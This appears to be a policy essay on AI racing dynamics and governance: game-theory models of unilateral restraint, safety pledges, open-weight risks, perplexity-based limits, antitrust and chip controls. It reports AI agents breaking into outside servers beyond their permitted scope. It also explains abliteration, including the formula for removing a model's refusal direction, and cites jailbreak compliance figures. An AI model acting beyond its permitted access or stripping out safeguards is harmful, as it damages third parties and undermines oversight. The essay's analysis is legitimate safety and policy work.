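At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if the others do.

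Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response. This is the best theoretical support for a lab acting alone, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment. Labs write their own policies and have rewritten them, which makes their promises harder for a rival to rely on.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. When they race, each uses 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit, all three nearly stop this research for a time, and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab nearly stops, the other two each cut their share to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. One lab's restraint therefore reduces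 the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the common rule does.

That is a substantial benefit, but the restrained lab gives up nearly all its research to get it. Giving up less reduces the risk less. If one lab cuts its share to 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 65%, compared with 40% if all three do. And when the prize for winning is small compared with what the labs would keep anyway, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

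Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the racing labs would choose 50%. He also assumed that spending on safety stays fixed and that each lab picks one research share and keeps it. The exact percentages don't mean much, but the direction of the result is more useful.

Labs can watch each other and change speed, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed pace. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low compared with the profits from advancing, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. At levels of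 danger in between, either racing or restraint can be stable.

In this middle range, restraint works only if the other firm slows down too. In one example, a leader slows to the safe pace and a rival that was behind catches up. If the rival then slows down as well, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short period of safety, loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

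Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder. If safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can gain three months' worth of extra progress before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded outside evaluators. The 2013 model gave a seemingly opposite result about information because a team in it can use what it learns only to decide how many risks to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use what it learns to reward a rival that slows down.

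Distrust can also keep firms racing. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't start again once they stop, each suspecting that the other may be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

People behave somewhat like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players took their opponent's previous behaviour into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A careful leader may therefore get the least cooperation from the companies chasing it. However, such games can be less risky for players than a real race would be for labs. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), only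 the winner can suffer from the risks it took and the loser keeps its earnings, so a player need not fear a rival's recklessness as a lab would.

### What a lead can buy

One way for a careful lab to use its lead is to do safety work, as the leader does in the 2013 model. This fails if the work takes longer than the lead lasts, or if the lab doesn't know what is wrong with its model. It also doesn't make the rivals' models any safer. In Gan's calibration, three months of safety research cuts the later danger from a lab's own models by about 23%. If one of three equal labs pauses for that long and the others change nothing, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 72% at best.

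Sharing methods can do more, particularly if they reduce how much precautions slow a team down, and it doesn't require anyone to become more virtuous. In the 2013 model, halving this loss of speed has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and an enmity of 1, doubling μ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

Some of the benefit of sharing a safety method is lost because labs that feel safer go faster. Gan calculates that making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but only to 66% once they speed up. Sharing also fails if the method is too burdensome for a rival to bother with, or if using it requires training details that would help the rival build more capable models.

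A lab can also build defences before anyone else has a comparable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic's Mythos, before its release, found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. The software's maintainers can fix these flaws before a less careful company releases a model that can exploit them.

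But finding a flaw is often quicker than getting everyone to install the fix. If the lab is three months ahead of a rival and a hospital takes six months to update its systems, the hospital is exposed for three months. Defences are also least useful against attacks nobody has foreseen, which are the most worrying kind from a misaligned model.

A lab can also use its lead to persuade governments by showing them what is coming. According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos in April 2026 pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry. This may be the most valuable use of a lead, because a government can restrain companies that no rival could persuade.

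Government action is also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A lead of a few months may run out before a legislature holds its first vote. Officials who see a dangerous capability demonstrated may also wrongly conclude that their country must get it first. And they have economic reasons to hesitate. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

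The ways a lab can use its lead partly conflict. If it shows officials a new capability, its rivals also learn that the capability is possible, which may shorten the lead it needs for the other uses.

### Reckless companies can be good at their jobs

A company careless enough to ignore safety might be too badly run to reach the frontier, in which case its lack of restraint would not matter. The 2013 model gives this some support. When each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, the reckless teams are the weak ones and rarely win.

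Cutting corners often makes a company more competitive, according to *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book warning against superintelligent AI. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. A flaw that Boeing managers knew about and played down caused two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both remained giants in demanding industries.

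Two famous examples show that an organisation can be excellent at engineering and poor at safety. They can't show how often careless companies succeed, and both companies were already very large before they took those safety shortcuts. In AI, engineering skill is easy to separate from safety, because a company can skip a month of testing without making its model less capable. OpenAI was among the most capable AI developers when it ran hacking tests without its usual monitors.

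Some of the worst companies may still fail through incompetence, but either the race model or the unilateralist's curse needs only a competent company that is slightly less careful than its rivals.

### Would an early accident stop the others?

A frightening but limited accident might get rivals to hold back when persuasion can't. Tan thinks it wouldn't, because the prize for finishing first would remain. But his model treats the danger as known, and people can learn from an accident that they had underestimated it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, an industry that raises its estimate of the danger can leave the range where only racing is stable, though it may then be in the middle range, where firms still need to trust each other.

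The events of summer 2026 were a partial test of whether one lab's restraint stops a rival. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Axios, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They said no lab could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

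The other labs did not stop in response. Anthropic halted some work that summer, but it did so because of break-ins by its own models. Each company responded mainly to its own accidents, and the pauses lasted weeks. A rival can always blame an accident on the other company's carelessness, which is easier to believe when that company really was careless. A worse accident might have a stronger effect, but a lab can't rely on one to stop its rivals without accepting that someone will be hurt first.

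## Which developers remain outside, and how close are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026, and both had already made public promises about safety. Some capable developers have signed none of the main international pledges, and the best of them seem to be several months behind. But signing has not always meant much, because the newest pledges contain no clear promise to hold a model back.

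### What the signatories promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that point. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

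The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By that spring, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, and Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China were among those that hadn't. SaferAI gave 12 published frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests that the companies had left out a lot.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a narrower membership. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Executives of six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator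 checks them independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

In early December, the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. The standards for internal controls and the board committees are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. According to 凤凰网, the "key areas" that the controls must cover were still not fully defined. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

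The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks teeth.

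The list of signatories changed within a day. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, and noted that the list was still open. The next day, the Dutch government listed nine countries and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company, no longer appeared. The United States took part in the discussions but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

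| Developers | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Zhipu, MiniMax | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | No | No | No |

(Elon Musk signed the Accord for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Zhipu, MiniMax and the three developers in the last row are Chinese.)

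The Seoul pledge is the oldest of these and has the strongest terms, since only its signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. A company could follow the Accord and the Paris Call and still release a model that its own staff considered misaligned, as long as it disclosed the risk, was working on the problem and broke no national safety standard. The newer pledges improve on Seoul in one respect, because an outside auditor with access to the controls could check whether a company was doing what it claimed.

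In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting convened by King Charles. The principles say developers should make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.

### Who the promises miss

DeepSeek has signed none of the three pledges in the table, but it joined 16 other Chinese companies in a domestic safety pledge in December 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has an interest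 in American companies looking good, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias.

Signing a commitment doesn't guarantee much better behaviour. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025, just in time for the Paris deadline. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in July without a safety report. It published the revised framework and a short report on Grok 4 in August. xAI faced no formal consequence for the delay, and 13 months later Musk signed the Accord at the White House.

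The hardest outsiders to reach may be people who have copies of open-weight models, rather than developers. When a company releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run a copy, alter it and pass it on, and the company cannot recall those copies.

One way of altering them, which people call abliteration, is surprisingly simple. Arditi and colleagues described the method behind it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. The researchers recorded these numbers for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, which the model uses to represent something like "refuse this". With r scaled to length 1, they could remove it from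 the model's calculations:

x′ = x − (r · x)r

The model's internal activations can then no longer vary along that direction, and it largely stops refusing. Someone can make the same change permanent by editing the published parameters, without retraining the model. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found little damage to their other abilities.

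People also alter models for better reasons. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and published the result. DeepSeek had no control over this, and a careful developer would have no more control over someone who removed its model's safety training.

Signatories of the Paris Call "acknowledge" the risk from abliteration and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't promise any particular step. Their promise to build shutdown mechanisms applies only to operations within their control, which excludes every copy of a model on somebody else's computer.

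### How far behind the outsiders are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

To get a figure in months, Epoch first needs a single scale for models that took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's ability, C, exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, D:

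expected score = σ(a(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the published scores together, then compares the dates when models first reached the same ability. If an American model first reached a certain ability in January and a Chinese model first reached it in August, the lag is seven months, no matter how much the best American model has improved by August.

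In May 2026, CAISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had suggested three to six months in its technical report. CAISI, a US government body, may have overstated the gap, and DeepSeek may have understated it, since those errors would suit their interests.

A more innocent explanation is that CAISI and the developers used different tests. CAISI included some questions that weren't public, whereas developers report mostly on well-known benchmarks, which they can unintentionally train towards. This training makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is. The lag also varies by subject. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, so an average over all subjects may understate how far it trailed in hacking.

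The estimated gap also depends on which group of models is measured. In October 2025, Epoch calculated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, less than half its later figure for Chinese models. The two groups overlap, but some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, were not Chinese.

Based on the 2026 estimates, four to eight months is a reasonable guess for the lag in the first half of that year. But the estimates compare released models, and the leading American labs have stronger ones they haven't released. The estimates also predate the models of autumn 2026. The developers outside have also continued to advance. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. He mentions this as one reason people had begun to take automated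 AI research more seriously.

### The time that restraint buys

Suppose a lab withholds a model because it finds that the model is dangerous. If every other company that signed the Accord also held back, and outsiders were four to eight months behind, the public would have roughly that long before an outsider released an equally capable model. A hospital that takes six months to update its systems would have enough time if the lag were eight months, but not if it were four.

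One lab acting alone causes less delay, because its closest rivals are other American companies, which Amodei says are only a few months behind. Suppose the nearest rival is two months behind and the best open-weight developer is seven. The lab's restraint then delays the first comparable product by two months and the first comparable model that anyone can download by up to seven. The second delay may matter more, because a government could still press the American rival to withdraw its model or restrict who uses it, but nobody could withdraw or restrict the downloaded copies.

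These figures assume that the outsiders advance at the same speed whatever the leader does. But withholding a model could slow the outsiders that use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If losing access to those outputs slowed an outsider to 80% of its previous speed, closing a seven-month gap would take 8.75 months, which would give the public about seven more weeks. This benefit depends on the lab keeping the model's outputs and parameters secure, and it disappears if another company releases an equally good model to copy.

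A lag also measures only when someone else could build a comparable model, and not whether that model would share the leader's fault.

### What attackers already do with open models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software that directs a model through a long series of hacking attempts. Security professionals first built these tools for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent tool, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

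The NCSC attributed the low costs largely to the wide availability of these tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to company-hosted models. The agency gave no breakdown, so it isn't clear how many of the attacks depended on open-weight models. Some of the attackers would presumably have used a reseller if no open model had been available.

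An AI agent can search more thoroughly than most human attackers, learn from each failure immediately and keep going all night. It can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, when these might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses being attacked were new, and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

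That is reassuring, with some qualifications. The current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. The NCSC is also less likely to have seen any quiet attacks. Many organisations have neglected good practice for years, which is why the old weaknesses were still there to exploit.

These attacks also differ from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents did something their developer didn't want. Here the models did what the attackers asked, so in Pachocki's terms they showed goal alignment without value alignment. The attacks are therefore evidence of how quickly people put outsiders' models to harmful use, but not of how often those models misbehave by themselves.

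A week after its warning, the NCSC published a more urgent one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and install security fixes within hours. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months, a model that anyone can download might pass the same test between April and August 2027. By then, fixing only familiar weaknesses may no longer prevent nearly all attacks.

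### The argument over open weights

In July 2026, 235 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open-weight models. OpenAI signed later. Willison quotes the signatories' argument that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also warned that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. In their view, if many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

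OpenAI's record supports the point about detection, since its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Open models have also been useful for alignment research. Arditi and colleagues needed access to models' internal calculations to find the refusal direction, and the automated researchers at Anthropic ran their experiments on small open models. A hospital or a government may also prefer a model it can run on its own computers because no foreign company can switch it off.

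Many of the signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. The letter also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models, and a company that trains on the outputs of other companies' models has an obvious interest in keeping the practice legal.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Amodei published a reply warning that people might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's interests are opposite to Nvidia's, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and cheap open ones compete with them.

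The two sides agree on more than their letters suggest. Most of the benefits come from models well behind the frontier, while most of the danger comes from models close to it. The difficult case is a capable model that adds only slightly to what people can already download. Its developer can fairly say that withholding it would achieve little, but every developer can say the same of its own release compared with the previous one. Ten releases that each made attackers 5% more effective would together make them about 63% more effective (1.05¹⁰). Competitor clauses can weaken safeguards in the same gradual way.

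Before releasing a model, a developer can test how dangerous others could make it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Such a test is much more informative than testing the version that users first download. But OpenAI could try only the methods of alteration it knew about in 2025, and anyone who invents a better one can apply it to the copies already in circulation.

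## What could bind developers that do not volunteer?

A developer that has promised nothing still needs customers, chips and a country to operate from, and each of these gives somebody else a way to restrain it. The mildest proposals instead rely on the leading labs to agree on limits, in the hope that other developers will follow.

### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, 1,224 people at frontier AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their only request was that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that anyone would need to control the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had spoken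 to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. The statement is good evidence that many people building these models want a way to slow down, but it is not binding.

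In September, leaders of both companies went further. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" to replace the labs' own policies, and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Neither said how to measure that progress.

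### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki suggested a measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities, p, that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

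log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time. The percentages below are those scores converted into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
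| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what those further abilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He therefore wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

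In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the chief scientist didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. His colleagues said OpenAI wasn't yet making a specific proposal. So it is unclear who would check the scores, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded a limit.

Scores from different labs are hard to compare because they depend on how each lab's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a 25% chance. If one lab treats the word as a single token, its score is 1.39 per token. If the other splits it into two tokens, each with a 50% chance, its score is 0.69 per token, although both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive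 comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment was not hard. The labs would also need to test on the same text, which none of them had used for training.

The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI learned to train models to reason. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but very little else until the end of 2025.

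Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. He compared the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, corrected for differences in tokens, with their scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, but he is not certain that it does. The slowdown could be smaller because labs that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

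A lab could also sabotage its model's perplexity score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Davidmanheim accepts this but thinks that most other measures would be easier to manipulate. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, so the score can mislead even if no lab cheats.

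Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system would have to mitigate. Mowshowitz has called on Google and the other leading labs to publish their scores as well.

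The exchange has some value even if it leads to no limit, because two close rivals have each revealed information that helps the other, and a joint slowdown would need that kind of openness. Perplexity seems better suited to an early warning than to a limit. Outsiders would know from a sharp fall that a much stronger model was coming, but they could not conclude from a steady score that a lab had stopped advancing.

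### When competition law gets in the way

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to an analysis in Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause is a hard case because its purpose is to delay products that customers want.

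Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly supported it. The subscribers also cite the July statement as evidence that the plan had begun earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down alone.

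Companies do not break competition law merely by making similar decisions independently, and publicly praising a rival's essay is far from signing a contract. But even a weak legal case can worry companies' lawyers. A comment by the International Center for Law & Economics describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models, using only models that were already public. Fear of competition law may discourage them from sharing unreleased models, where early testing would do the most good.

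Labs could avoid the problem by each adopting a limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. That is safest when the promise is unconditional, because a conditional offer starts to resemble a proposed deal. Lawfare quotes a market leader that made such an offer, expecting to slow down "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so".

They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. According to an article in ProMarket, the department issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter makes a government lawsuit much less likely but doesn't rule one out, and it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

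Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes further than a letter. The headline indicates that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

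It is reasonable to suspect that a slowdown would favor the leading lab. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race, and if everyone slows down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. A fixed limit on capability would instead let companies below the limit keep advancing until they catch up with the leaders. The greater danger to small companies is the fixed cost of compliance. A $20 million safety case is trivial for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would avoid most of this harm.

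If a government ordered every lab to slow down, the labs would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other. This is the simplest way to avoid the problem of a deal between competitors, and it would also bind labs that never wanted one.

### Europe's powers and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act already binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, it doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

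Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month, after the break-ins by their agents. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a research prototype it never meant to sell, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The Commission could answer that the conditions became real-world when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. It could also point out that, as Nolan reported, the attack involved the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which was no longer just a research project.

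If the exemption covers internal tests that go wrong, Europe's strongest powers don't apply at the stage where the worst known incidents of 2026 happened. Even if it doesn't, a company that never sells in Europe still escapes those powers, as does anyone who secretly alters a downloaded model.

The Commission is also pursuing two companies that reported their own incidents. A less open company might conclude that saying nothing is safer. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, so silence could also be a violation, but the Commission would have to find out about the incident some other way.

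### Bans proposed in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the bill's breadth in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A list of precursor traits broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may also cover products people already use.

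Casar has since called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This is closer to what many people in the labs fear, but it is hard to define. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote the large majority of the code the company was adding to its codebase, according to Nolan. If that counts as AI building better AI, the ban would outlaw ordinary work at Anthropic. If the ban covers only systems that improve themselves with no human involvement, a lab could comply by having one employee approve every change with little review.

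Amodei favours a waiting period before a lab uses a new model for research, and this would be easier to enforce. An inspector would need to establish only when training ended and when research use began, and the company's computer logs should contain both dates. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules.

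Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Any such law would be strictest on the leading American companies. The best outsiders are roughly four to eight months behind, so an American pause longer than that would give up the lead unless something slowed the outsiders too.

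### Chips

Export controls are the only tool already in use that can constrain a developer without its cooperation. American controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could still rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The US government responded with a rule, effective 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

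The rule puts the legal burden on suppliers of computing power, because the United States can punish them much more easily than it can punish a lab in Beijing. Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is, but a lab can rent through a shell company or spread its work over several providers.

The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that meant progress at half the speed, an outsider seven months behind would need 14 months to match a model that an American lab had withheld. The estimate is uncertain because a company that releases half as often may improve its models more with each release, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful.

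Export controls on chips slow Chinese labs but don't necessarily make them safer. A lab with half the chips may decide that it can't spare any for monitoring. The controls also treat every Chinese company alike, so a lab that adopts excellent safeguards gets no more chips than one with none. They give China a reason to build its own chips, and if it succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of pressure. The controls gain time, but they would do more for safety if the United States offered to relax them in return for safeguards that it could verify.

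### A treaty and how to check it

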